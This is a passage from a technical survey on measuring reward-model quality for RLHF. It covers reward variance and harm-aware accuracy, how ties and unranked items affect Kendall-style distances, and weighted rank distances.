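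Repeated labels help a little. If many people judge the same pair, the share who prefer each response gives an estimate of the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. The method fails for large gaps, which influence the correlation most. At a gap of 8 points, judges almost never choose the worse response, so a hundred unanimous labels cannot distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 12.

The usual substitute is a gold reward model. The distance then measures how far a reward model is from the gold model, but doesn't detect errors that they share. When there is no target at all, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between many reward models and looking for clusters. They argue that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct, because several methods arrived at similar results. This agreement is weak evidence if the models learned from the same preference data, since they may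 all have learned the same mistakes.

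## Measures that depend on the model being trained

The distances described so far compare a reward model with its target and ignore the policy that the reward model will train. Some researchers think no such distance can be enough to evaluate a reward model, because the effect of an error depends on what the policy already does. Much of the argument for this view comes from papers by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues, two overlapping teams at Princeton University.

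In one experiment, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with the same public reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, on the same prompts. A gold reward model served as the target, and a GPT model compared each model's responses before and after training.

| Language model | Change in target reward | Wins against starting version |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | 70% |
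| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | 1% |

The reward model has a pairwise accuracy of 83% on the training prompts, whichever language model is trained with it. Of 13 reward models, it led to the highest target reward for OLMo and the lowest for each of the other three language models. A distance between the reward model and the target would be the same for all four language models, so it could not have predicted both results.

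### How a response gains probability

In the simplest setting that Shang and colleagues analyze, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, called a logit, and the response's probability is proportional to e^logit. Policy gradient changes the logit of response y at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of y, r(y) is its score, and V is the policy's average score. In a real language model, responses share internal features, so raising one response also tends to raise others like it.

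The formula also determines how fast the average target reward rises. If t(y) is the target reward of y, and T is the policy's average target reward, that speed is

Σ π(y)² × (r(y) − V) × (t(y) − T)

This example uses the four responses A to D, with target rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0, and two policies. The even policy gives each response 25% of the time. The weak policy gives A 1% of the time and each of the others 33%. The table shows how fast the target reward rises at the start of training.

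| Training reward | Scores for A, B, C, D | Discordant pairs | Even policy | Weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| M1 | 9, 10, 1, 0 | 1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| M2 | 10, 1, 9, 0 | 1 | 1.1 | −1.7 |
| M6 | 10, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

M6 ranks every response correctly, but the weak policy learns less than a fifth as fast from it as from the target. M1 has a pair in the wrong order, but the policy learns faster from it than from the target because M1 gives extra reward to B, which the policy already produces often. This advantage is temporary, since a policy trained on M1 for long enough will settle on B and never learn to prefer A.

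### Reward variance

M6 is a poor teacher for the weak policy because it gives B, C and D nearly the same score, and the policy produces little else. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance:

Var = Σ π(y) × (r(y) − V)²

The variance of scores under a policy is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from that policy. Under the even policy, M6 has a variance of 15.7, not far below the target's 20.5. Under the weak policy, its variance is only 1.5, compared with 16.5 for the target.

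Razin and colleagues prove that low variance makes training slow. The time needed to gain any fixed amount of reward is at least a constant times Var^(−1/3), where Var is the variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound applies to gains in both the target reward and the reward model's score.

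The reason is that training follows the slope of the average score. If all the likely responses score about the same, moving probability from one to another hardly changes the average, so the slope is close to zero. A small slope could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives are small, which prevents this.

High variance doesn't guarantee good training. Under the weak policy, M2 has the same variance as the target, but training on it initially lowers the target reward.

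Variance also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so models need a common scale before their variances can be compared. Razin and colleagues doubt that scaling up the rewards fixes slow training, and in their preliminary experiments it did not change the results. In practice, developers estimate the slope from a few sampled responses. When the variance is low, that estimate may be mostly noise, and scaling amplifies the noise too.

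### Accurate models that teach badly

Since the order of the responses doesn't determine the variance, a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. Razin and colleagues prove this with two examples. The first reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them all nearly equal scores, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second gives a high score to one good response and low scores to the rest, in the wrong order. With 100 possible responses, it ranks at most 2% of the pairs correctly, but the policy still learns the good response quickly as long as that response isn't too rare at the start.

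The accurate model can fail for reasons other than its scale. The construction also works if the model gives a very high score to a response that the policy almost never produces, which is M6's problem with the weak policy.

The best reward model can also depend on the policy being trained. Suppose X and Y are both excellent responses, and one reward model rewards only X while another rewards only Y. A policy that sometimes produces X but almost never Y learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes produces Y but almost never X.

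None of this carries over to best-of-n, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, based a training method on this theory. For each group of responses, they replace the scores with new ones that have the same average, do not reverse any pair, and have the largest possible variance within fixed limits. They report that this makes GRPO training significantly more efficient. The new scores take at most three values (the maximum, the minimum and one in between), so many strict preferences become ties. The Kemeny distance counts each new tie as half a reversal, so if the original order was correct, the adjusted rewards are further from the target even though training with them is faster.

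### Testing reward variance

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a gold reward model as the target and trained five reward models on its preferences. The share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses ranged from 0% to 100%, which gave the models different variances. They made a sixth model by dividing the target's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This model ranked the responses to each prompt perfectly but had a low variance. They then put all the models on a common scale and used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model.

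The table shows how well various properties of the six reward models correlated with the gain in target reward after one epoch of training.

| Property | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy on responses from other models | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 |

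These correlations are limited evidence because they come from only six models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. With six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. In four variations of the experiment, such as using a smaller language model or a different target, the Pearson correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy did better than variance alone each time, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.89.

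The accurate but slow model is good evidence against relying on pairwise accuracy, but weaker evidence against STARC. Shrinking the model's scores on half of the prompts leaves its accuracy at 100%, but moves it away from the target under STARC, which uses a single scale for all prompts. If the target's rewards vary equally in the two halves, the Pearson distance after centering each prompt's scores is 0.38.

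In the same experiment, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the target reward faster for the first couple of epochs than training on the target itself. This is a problem for every distance, because the target's distance from itself is always zero. The lead did not last, and with longer training on imperfect models the target reward leveled off sooner and could even fall. Accurate models also typically reached the same target reward with the policy closer to its starting point.

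Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models on several policies, and the best one varied by policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the largest gain of the four (0.32) for a version of Llama-3.2-1B that the researchers had fine-tuned, but the smallest (0.10) for the developer's instruction-tuned version. When the researchers repeated the training of their version with GRPO instead of RLOO (both are policy gradient methods), RM-Tulu-V2-8B gave the smallest gain, though the four gains were too close to separate. The best reward model may depend on the algorithm as well as the policy, but some of the variation could be chance.

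More recent work on reward models that compare two stories in writing supports the same conclusion. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that models that reason before choosing agreed with a gold evaluator more often than models that answer directly. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the models that answer directly reached a higher peak quality, as judged by the same evaluator. The two kinds of reward model also learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

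### Benign, beneficial and harmful errors

Shang and colleagues sort the errors of a reward model by their effect on training.

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the policy almost never produces gets the wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response, more likely than the best one, gets a low score | Can be beneficial |
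| A bad response outscores the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to produce it |
| A bad response, more likely than the best one, gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall |

The benign errors follow from the logit formula, since the logit of a response with a below-average score falls and a rare response has little influence. However, rarity makes an error harmless only for a limited time. The proof requires the response's initial probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts.

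The beneficial error is harder to believe, but a small example that Shang and colleagues simulate shows how it works. The best response has a target reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and three bad ones have −1. The policy starts by giving the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50%, and each bad one 15%. Its average reward is 0, so if it trains on the target, the logits of the two better responses initially rise at these rates:

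- best: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05
- mediocre: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The mediocre response therefore becomes more likely, while the best response and the bad ones become less likely. By the time the mediocre response has a probability of 90%, the best response's probability has fallen to about 2%. Training then stalls because the policy gives almost the same response every time, which leaves few different responses to compare.

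Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a score of −1. The policy's average score is then −0.9. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 while all the others fall, so the policy moves directly toward the best response.

Shang and colleagues prove that training on the correct reward instead of the erroneous one can cause an arbitrarily long delay. Let p be the initial probability of the best response. As p shrinks, the time needed to get close to the maximum reward grows at least as fast as p^(−14/13) with the correct reward, and at most as fast as 1/p with the erroneous one. The exponents are close, so p has to fall about 8,000-fold for the ratio between these bounds to double. The proof therefore guarantees a much smaller advantage for the erroneous reward than "arbitrarily long" suggests, although the real advantage may be larger.

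Initial reward variance is misleading in this example. It is 0.82 with the correct reward and 0.19 with the error, yet the error leads to faster training. The correct reward loses its variance as the policy settles on the mediocre response.

The theorem assumes that the responses share no features. If the mediocre response closely resembles the best one, rewarding it also makes the best one more likely, so scoring it low can do harm. Whether this kind of error helps therefore depends on how the language model represents the two responses, which an evaluator usually doesn't know.

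A similar effect appeared in a test with the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Each response had to meet two constraints, such as starting with a verb and having each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. When only fully correct responses earned a reward, the model learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

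### Harm-aware accuracy

Evaluators seldom know the target rewards, so they can't tell which of these errors a reward model makes. Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which needs only preference labels and some responses from the policy. Plain accuracy counts a question as correct if the preferred response outscores all the dispreferred ones. Harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if all the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average, so the condition is

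highest dispreferred score < max(preferred score, V)

For example, a reward model that scores A to D as 10, 9, 0 and 1 has C and D in the wrong order. Its harm-aware accuracy is still 100%, because D, the response it wrongly ranks higher, scores below the even policy's average of 5. M1 and M2 stay at 5/6, because the response that each wrongly ranks higher scores above the average. M1 teaches the weak policy faster than the target does, but this doesn't raise its harm-aware accuracy, since the measure can ignore an error but can't count it in a model's favor.

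Shang and colleagues tested the measure by training each of the four language models with each of the 13 reward models. It generally predicted the gain in target reward better than plain accuracy did, but the Spearman correlation stayed below 0.4 for all four. In their published scores, the correlation rose from −0.11 with plain accuracy to just under 0.4 with the new measure for the smaller Llama model, and from 0.14 to 0.29 for the larger one. For OLMo, it was about −0.2 with either measure. For Qwen, it was 0.34 with both, because dispreferred responses almost never scored below that model's average, so the new rule for discounting errors applied to very few of them. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to produce did not consistently help.

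Harm-aware accuracy also did not predict the failure of internlm2-1_8b-reward. After training on this reward model, the smaller Llama model lost 99% of comparisons with its starting version, even though the reward model's harm-aware accuracy for that Llama model was 85%. Four reward models with lower harm-aware accuracy raised the target reward.

### The price of depending on the policy

Subtracting harm-aware accuracy from 1 does not give a metric. Suppose a reward model, M7, scores A to D as 10, 1, 2 and 0, and the policy chooses each response equally often. M7 has B and C in the wrong order, but C's score of 2 is below the average of 3.25, so M7 is at distance zero from the target. If M7 is the target instead, the distance is 1/6, because B's score of 9 is above the average of 5, so the measure is not symmetric. The triangle inequality also fails. M2 ranks the responses exactly as M7 does,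 so M2 is at distance zero from M7, and M7 is at distance zero from the target, but M2 is at distance 1/6 from the target. An evaluator who replaces an expensive target with a cheaper substitute therefore can't use the distance between them to bound the error, as a metric would allow.

The measure also needs new responses from every language model. Shang and colleagues used ten per prompt, which takes little compute compared with training. A more serious drawback is that no single leaderboard can rank reward models for every use if the ranking changes with the policy and the training algorithm. This matters less to a developer who has a particular policy in mind than to a benchmark publisher, who doesn't know which policies people will train.

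Shang and colleagues reply that this dependence is desirable because the usefulness of a reward model varies with the policy. They object to EPIC, DARD and STARC for the same reason, since a change that preserves the order of all policies can slow training and a change that alters the order can speed it up. The internlm2-1_8b-reward results support their reply but are also a reason not to rely on harm-aware accuracy yet. Both teams' theorems are mainly about how quickly the target reward rises, whereas STARC is meant to limit how much reward a policy can lose, so a developer may care about both. A developer who has already chosen a policy could also run a short training trial with each candidate reward model. Such trials take more computation, but harm-aware accuracy would have to predict much better than it does now to make them unnecessary.

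## How ties and missing comparisons are scored

Suppose a reward model gives every response a score of 5. It never ranks one response above another, so it has no discordant pairs with the target ordering A B C D. A distance that only counts discordant pairs is therefore zero for this model, the same as for a perfect one. Other common measures do not score the two models the same.

| Measure | Result for the constant model |
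|---|---|
| Discordant pairs | 0 out of 6 |
| Discordant pairs plus 1/2 per tie | 3 out of 6 |
| Kendall's tau-b | undefined |
| Strict pairwise accuracy | 0% |

The middle value, 3 out of 6, fits the results of using the model. With ties broken at random, best-of-n returns a random response, worth 5 on average in the running example, compared with 10 for a perfect model and 0 for a model with the order reversed. Policy gradient training doesn't change the policy, because no response scores above the average.

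Few reward models give every response the same score, but ties are common in some kinds of data. In the English-German translation ratings that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) analyze in *Ties Matter*, human experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of pairs. Malik and colleagues found that language models acting as judges also produce ties, often giving several responses the same rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

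### What a tie can mean

A tie may express indifference, meaning that the two items are equally good. Such a tie is a judgment that can be right or wrong. For example, "red" and "green" are equally good as colors of the rainbow, so a model that scores "red" far above "green" has made a mistake.

A tie may also express ignorance. A judge who cannot tell which of two proofs is better has not claimed that they are equally good. An evaluator can leave such a pair out or count it as half an error, which is what a random guess would score on average. But leaving these pairs out lets a model avoid errors by declining to rank difficult pairs.

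Finally, a tie may be a rounding effect, where one item is better but the scale is too coarse to record it. If a labeler sorts 100 responses into five grades of 20, then 950 of the 4,950 pairs are tied. A reward model with no ties ranks all 950, but the labels can't be used to check those rankings. If each tied pair counts as half an error, even a model that ranks every pair correctly has a distance of 475.

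That penalty is the same for every model without ties, so it raises all their distances equally and doesn't change which of them is closest. How ties are scored affects the comparison only if some models produce ties themselves.

### The tie penalty

Fagin, Kumar and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Partial Rankings*, made the cost of a tie an explicit parameter, p. If D is the number of discordant pairs and E is the number of pairs tied in exactly one of the two orderings, the Kendall distance with penalty p is

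K⁽ᵖ⁾ = D + p × E

Pairs tied in both orderings add nothing to the distance. Suppose a judge rates A and B at 9, and C and D at 2. Compared with the target order A B C D, the judge has two ties and no reversals, so its distance is 2p. M1, which swaps A and B, is at distance 1 for any p. The judge is therefore closer to the target than M1 if p is below 1/2, equally close if p is 1/2, and further away if p is above 1/2.

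A small p breaks the triangle inequality. Write (A B C) for three items that are all tied, and compare the direct distance from A B C to C B A with the detour through the tie:

- direct: 3 reversals, so the distance is 3
- through (A B C): 3 ties on the way in and 3 on the way out, so the total is 6p

The detour is at least as long as the direct route only if p is 1/2 or more. With p = 0.4, the detour is 2.4, which is shorter than the direct route. When p is at least 1/2, the triangle inequality always holds, because it holds for each pair of items and the distance is a sum over pairs. Cicirello (2019), in *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance*, reports Fagin and colleagues' finding that the measure is a metric for p from 1/2 to 1 and a "near metric" for p between 0 and 1/2.

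In a near metric, the triangle inequality holds up to a constant factor. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) shows that this is equivalent to staying within constant multiples of a true metric. Here the factor is 1/(2p), so with p = 0.4 the distance between two orderings is at most 1.25 times the sum of their distances to any third. An evaluator who replaces a target that is hard to obtain with an easier substitute can still bound the resulting error, but less tightly than with a true metric. With p = 0 there is no bound, because the constant model is at distance zero from every ordering, including two that are opposites.

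Setting p to 1/2 gives the Kemeny distance at half its original scale, and only this value satisfies Kemeny's betweenness axiom.

Duchin and Tapp give this value a more practical meaning. K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾ is the expected number of discordant pairs when all ties in both orderings are broken according to the same randomly shuffled list of the items. They also show that the distance is still the length of a shortest path when there are ties, but each step merges two neighboring groups or splits one, instead of swapping two neighbors. A step that merges groups of r and s items, or splits a group into them, has length rs/2. Getting from the constant model to A B C D takes three splits, of lengths 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for a total of 3.

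Both orderings use the same shuffled list because, if each broke its ties independently, a pair tied in both would come out in opposite orders half the time. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that behaves as if ties were broken independently, adding 1/2 for each pair tied in either ranking or in both. The paper uses this distance to choose the voting rule whose results change least between two random halves of the voters. If ties added nothing, a rule that always declared everyone tied would win. Adding 1/2 prevents that, but it also puts an ordering with ties at a positive distance from itself, so it would penalize a reward model for correctly tying two equally good answers.

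### Worst-case tie-breaking

A more cautious evaluator might assume that ties will break in the worst way. The Hausdorff distance does this by replacing each weak ordering with the set of strict orderings that breaking its ties can produce. It takes the member of either set that is furthest from its nearest counterpart in the other set, and returns that distance. Duchin and Tapp give the formula that Fagin and colleagues proved:

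H = D + max(E₁, E₂)

where E₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ordering and E₂ the number tied only in the second. The constant model is at distance 6 from the target, as far away as a complete reversal. That is reasonable if an adversary breaks the ties, but too harsh if a coin does.

*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* uses a one-sided version. With the target first and the model second, it equals D plus the number of pairs tied only in the model. A model that only breaks the target's ties is at distance zero, while the constant model is still at distance 6 from a strict target. This suits a target whose ties mean that either order is acceptable. The distance is not symmetric, and exchanging the two orderings puts the constant model at distance zero.

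According to the same paper, one reason to want ties in a target is that merging neighboring items on which labelers are almost evenly split makes the consensus harder to manipulate.

The footrule needs a position for every item, and the usual choice for tied items is the average of the positions they occupy together. All four items of the constant model are then at position 2.5, and its footrule distance F from the target is 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 4. Fagin and colleagues proved that the bounds for strict orderings survive with this convention:

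K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾ ≤ F ≤ 2K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾

The Hausdorff distance is also between one and two times K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾, because the larger of E₁ and E₂ is at least half their sum. So two orderings that are close under one of these measures can't be far apart under another. But a factor of two is enough to separate 3 out of 6, which is chance level, from 6 out of 6, the worst possible result.

### Tau-b and tau-x

Researchers often report a correlation instead of a distance, and many software packages use tau-b when there are ties. If C is the number of pairs that both orderings rank strictly and in the same order, then

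τb = (C − D) / √(S₁ × S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the numbers of pairs that each ordering ranks strictly. Without ties, S₁ and S₂ both equal the total number of pairs, and the formula gives the ordinary tau. For the constant model, S₂ is zero and so is C − D, so the result is zero divided by zero.

Emond and Mason objected in 2002 that tau-b does not give a metric on weak orderings. For example, the ordering A (B C), where B and C are tied, has a tau-b of 0.82 with both A B C and A C B, which have a tau-b of 0.33 with each other. If distance is defined as 1 − τb, A B C and A C B are 0.67 apart, but their distances to the tied ordering add up to only 0.37, which violates the triangle inequality.

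Taking the square root repairs this distance as it does the Pearson distance, since tau-b is a correlation between two tables of scores. Amodio and colleagues describe these tables, which contain 1 where one item is ahead of another, −1 where it is behind, and 0 for a tie. With the root, the direct distance is 0.58 and the detour is 0.61. Tau-b is still undefined for the constant model, because its table contains only zeros.

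Emond and Mason's alternative, tau-x, changes one entry: a tied pair gets a score of 1 in both directions instead of 0. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by n(n − 1) gives the coefficient. Two orderings that share a tie now get full credit for it, and a tie against a strict preference adds zero, since its two entries cancel. The result is the Kemeny distance on another scale:

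τx = 1 − 4K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾ / (n(n − 1))

This is the formula for ordinary tau, with each tie counted as half a reversal. The constant model has a tau-x of 0 with any strict ordering and 1 with itself. Tau-x is the better choice for an evaluator who wants a correlation that is always defined and agrees with a proper distance.

### Unranked items

Labelers who look at ten responses may rank only their favorites. If the unranked responses are all worse than the ranked ones, the list is a weak ordering with one tie at the bottom, and the Kemeny distance applies without changes. The footrule needs a position for each unranked response. The averaged convention gives each the mean of the remaining positions, while the pessimistic convention puts them all last.

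Suppose one labeler lists only A and another lists only B. The averaged convention places the nine responses each labeler left out at position 6, so A and B each move 5 places and the footrule is 10. The pessimistic convention places them at position 10, so A and B each move 9 places and the footrule is 18.

Duchin and Tapp prefer the pessimistic convention. Under this convention, adding an item to the end of a ballot changes only that item's position, whereas under averaging it also shifts every item still unranked. The pessimistic footrule is therefore the length of a path of simple changes to a ballot, and the averaged footrule is not.

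The pessimistic convention is a poor choice when ties can occur anywhere, as Duchin and Tapp also show. Adapting their example, suppose that out of 100 responses, a target fails only numbers 1 and 2, while a judge fails only numbers 1 and 3. K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾ is 99. The averaged footrule is 100, which is within the bounds, but the pessimistic footrule is only 4, because it puts all the passing responses at position 98 and the failing ones at 100. With more passing responses, the gap between K⁽¹ᐟ²⁾ and the pessimistic footrule grows without limit, so averaging is safer for graded responses.

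Neither convention makes sense if the labeler never saw the missing responses. When rankings are merged, unranked items usually contribute nothing, as Amodio and colleagues describe. But tau-x still divides by the number of all pairs, so a labeler who saw two of four responses and agrees with the reward model about them gets a tau-x of only 0.17. Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating NIR*, prove that tau-x is inadequate for incomplete rankings and develop a replacement.

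Reward model benchmarks mostly use the simplest remedy, dividing by the number of pairs that somebody compared. This is ordinary pairwise accuracy, and it depends heavily on which pairs were compared. If nobody compared B with C, M2 ranks all five remaining pairs correctly and M1 only four, although M2's one mistake is much more serious. The result is not a metric either, because a labeler who compared only C and D has no disagreement with someone who prefers A to B or with someone who prefers B to A, even though those two disagree with each other.

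### When evaluators reward or punish ties

Deutsch and colleagues studied how these choices affect the evaluation of programs that score translations, which are much like reward models. The annual machine translation workshop WMT ranks these programs by their agreement with human ratings. Some of them almost never produce ties. On the 2022 English-German data, Metric-X gave tied scores to 0.7% of pairs, while a scorer that prompts GPT-4 did so for 70%.

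Ties can make scorers difficult to compare. For example, six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One scorer gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it finds all six tied pairs but reverses one other pair. Another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it reverses no pairs but misses all six ties.

| Measure | Finds the ties | Misses the ties |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WMT versions of tau | 0.78 | 1.00 |
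| Tau-x | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with ties | 93% | 60% |

The three versions of tau that WMT designed all ignore pairs with tied human scores, so they give the second scorer the same value as a perfect one.

One of these versions also treats a tie in the program's scores as a reversal. Breaking the ties at random then raises the correlation, because about half of the guesses are right. For a scorer called MaTESe, this raised it from −0.46 to about 0.15 without adding any information.

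Tau-b has the opposite weakness. WMT computed it separately for each source sentence and averaged the results, leaving out sentences where it was undefined. A program could therefore drop a difficult sentence by giving all its translations the same score. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores to a few values, its average tau-b rose by a large margin, but the average covered fewer sentences. The flaw also affected the real comparison, where MaTESe beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X won by 0.296 to 0.281.

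Their replacement is the share of all pairs on which the program's result matches the human one, where each pair can be ranked either way or tied. This equals 1 − K⁽¹⁾/N, where N is the number of pairs, so it is equivalent to a Kendall distance with the full penalty for ties. It penalizes a missed tie as much as a reversed pair, which is appropriate if human ties express indifference. Deutsch and colleagues argue that the ties in this data mostly do, because expert translators produced the ratings and most of the tied translations had no errors.

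Programs with continuous scores would do badly on this measure because they almost never produce an exact tie. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration. The evaluator treats any two scores within a threshold ε as tied, and picks the ε that gives the program its highest accuracy. Suppose the target puts A and B in one group and C and D in a lower one. M1 scores the four responses 9, 10, 1 and 0, so its accuracy is 4/6 without calibration and 6/6 with ε = 1. M6 scores them 10, 2, 1 and 0, and no threshold raises its accuracy above 4/6, because its score for B is much closer to those for C and D than to that for A.

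With calibration, the GPT-4 scorer ranked sixth of 18 on the English-German data, compared with first by tau-b and fifteenth by the version of tau that penalizes ties. The accuracies were close together. The best program reached 60.5%, and a constant scorer, included for comparison, reached 53.4% just by matching the human ties. An accuracy on this scale is hard to interpret without the constant scorer's result.

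One problem with calibration is that the evaluator fits ε to the same data that the test uses, and the fitted value may not carry over to other data. Thresholds from the 2021 Chinese-English data worked badly in 2022, perhaps because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. Another problem is that the calibrated verdicts may not form a weak ordering. With ε = 1, for example, a score of 2 ties with both 1 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not tie. Deutsch and colleagues also acknowledge that they know of no way to prove their method is fairer.

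### Several right answers

Benchmark builders who collect human votes can avoid having to score ties by discarding tied votes. Accuracy on the remaining votes is easy to interpret, but it cannot show whether a model strongly favors one of two equally good answers. If it does, a policy trained against that model will learn to give only the favored answer.

RewardBench 2, the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, tests for them directly. Its Ties subset has 102 prompts like the rainbow question, with several right answers and many wrong ones. A model's score is a weighted combination of two tests:

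- Every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.
- The gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers.

A model that scores red 9, green 8 and brown 3 passes both. A model that scores them 9, 5 and 4 passes only the first, because the gap between red and green, which are both correct, is larger than the gap between green and brown, which is wrong.

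This design requires neither exact ties nor a fitted threshold. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the result, since both gaps grow by the same factor. The constant model fails, as it should. However, somebody has to know which answers are right, so the method does not extend to ordinary preference data, where a tied vote may mean only that the voter was unsure.

The Ties subset measures something the rest of the benchmark partly misses. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average in the paper, 84.1, but scored 81.2 on Ties. LMUnit-llama3.1-70b had a lower average but scored 90.6 on Ties.

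On the benchmark's four-way questions, Malik and colleagues score a tie for the top rating as a random guess among the tied answers. A judge gets half a point if it gives its top rating to the right answer and one wrong answer, and a quarter of a point if it rates all four equally, as the constant model does.

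## Which errors should weigh more

With or without ties, the Kendall distance gives every pair of items the same weight, so it can't separate M1, which swaps A and B, from M2, which swaps B and C. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, who worked on web search, give three reasons to weight errors unequally:

- Position: mistakes near the top of a list do more harm, because users mostly look at the top.
- Importance: some items matter more than others, wherever they rank.
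- Similarity: swapping two near-duplicates should cost little, since the user gets almost the same thing either way.

These reasons can conflict. Weighting errors by position penalizes M1 more, because its mistake is at the top of the list, but weighting by similarity in reward penalizes M2 more, because it swaps responses with rewards of 9 and 1.

### Weights for items and pairs

To account for importance, Kumar and Vassilvitskii give each item i a positive weight wᵢ and make a discordant pair cost the product of its two weights:

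K_w = Σ wᵢ × wⱼ, over all discordant pairs

In the matching footrule, an item's place is the total weight of that item and everything ranked above it, instead of a count of positions. Each item adds its own weight times the change in its place. Suppose a, b and c have weights 1, 2 and 3, and the order changes from a b c to b c a. The discordant pairs contribute 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. In the footrule, a's place changes by 5, and the places of b and c each change by 1, so the total is 1 × 5 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 10.

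The bound for the unweighted measures, K ≤ F ≤ 2K, also holds for the weighted ones. An item of weight 3 behaves exactly like three items of weight 1 that always stay together, so the weighted distances are ordinary distances between longer lists.

An item's weight has to reflect what is at stake in ranking it correctly. A response with dangerous instructions deserves a large weight because it should come last. Kumar and Vassilvitskii use quality as the weight in an experiment with graded search results, but this can go badly wrong for reward models. With the target rewards as weights, M1's mistake adds 10 × 9 = 90 to the distance and M2's adds 9 × 1 = 9. If a model ranks D first and the rest correctly, the distance is only 0.1 × (10 + 9 + 1) = 2, even if D gets a small weight of 0.1 instead of its target reward of 0. Putting the worst response at the top would then look like a trivial error.

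Accounting for similarity requires a penalty Dᵢⱼ for each pair, and the distance is the sum of these penalties over the discordant pairs. If the penalty is the gap in target reward, M1 is at distance 1, M2 at 8, and the model that ranks D first at 20. These distances match the harm much better. Similarity of wording would be a poor substitute for the reward gap, since two proofs can differ by one sign and only one be correct.

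The sum of pair costs obeys the triangle inequality whatever the costs are. The footrule version obeys it only if the costs do, and the two measures are then within a factor of three of each other instead of two. The factor is larger because some pairs add a cost to one measure but not to the other. The proof replaces the cost of each such pair with the costs of the two pairs that link its items through a third item, and it uses no cost more than three times.

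Fixed weights on pairs are also the only weights that preserve Kemeny's betweenness axiom in full. In *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance Axioms, Aggregation, and Approximation*, Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) prove that a pseudometric on strict orderings satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a sum of fixed weights over the discordant pairs. The pseudometric is a metric if all the weights are positive.

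### Weights for positions

Position is harder to handle because an item's position changes from one ordering to the next. Kumar and Vassilvitskii start with a penalty for each swap of neighbors, such as the clicks that a search result would lose. In their data, the click rates for the top three results were 48.8%, 14.6% and 8.9%, so the penalty is 0.342 for swapping the first two and 0.057 for swapping the next two. Each item in a discordant pair then gets a weight, which is the average penalty per position for its move between the two orderings. The pair's penalty is the product of the two weights.

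Multiplying the weights squares the cost of a simple swap, so the top swap counts 36 times as much as the next one instead of six times. A more serious problem is that this distance can violate the triangle inequality, although their paper states that it doesn't. Suppose the top swap costs 1 and the next one 0.1:

- direct, from A B C to B A C: 1
- through A C B: 0.01 + 0.605 = 0.615

The triangle inequality holds for fixed item weights. The argument treats the position weights as item weights, but these weights depend on which two orderings are compared, so the three distances in the inequality use three different sets of weights.

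Farnoud and colleagues avoid the problem by relaxing Kemeny's betweenness axiom, which forces all swaps to have the same weight. For two orderings that disagree on more than one pair, they require distances to add up through at least one ordering in between, rather than through every one. They keep the renaming axiom and allow distinct orderings to be at distance zero. The distances that satisfy these conditions are exactly those that give each swap of neighbors a weight based on its position and take the smallest total weight of any sequence of swaps that turns one ordering into the other.

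For example, let the top swap cost 10 and the next one 3. There are two shortest routes from A B C to C B A:

- top, bottom, top: 10 + 3 + 10 = 23
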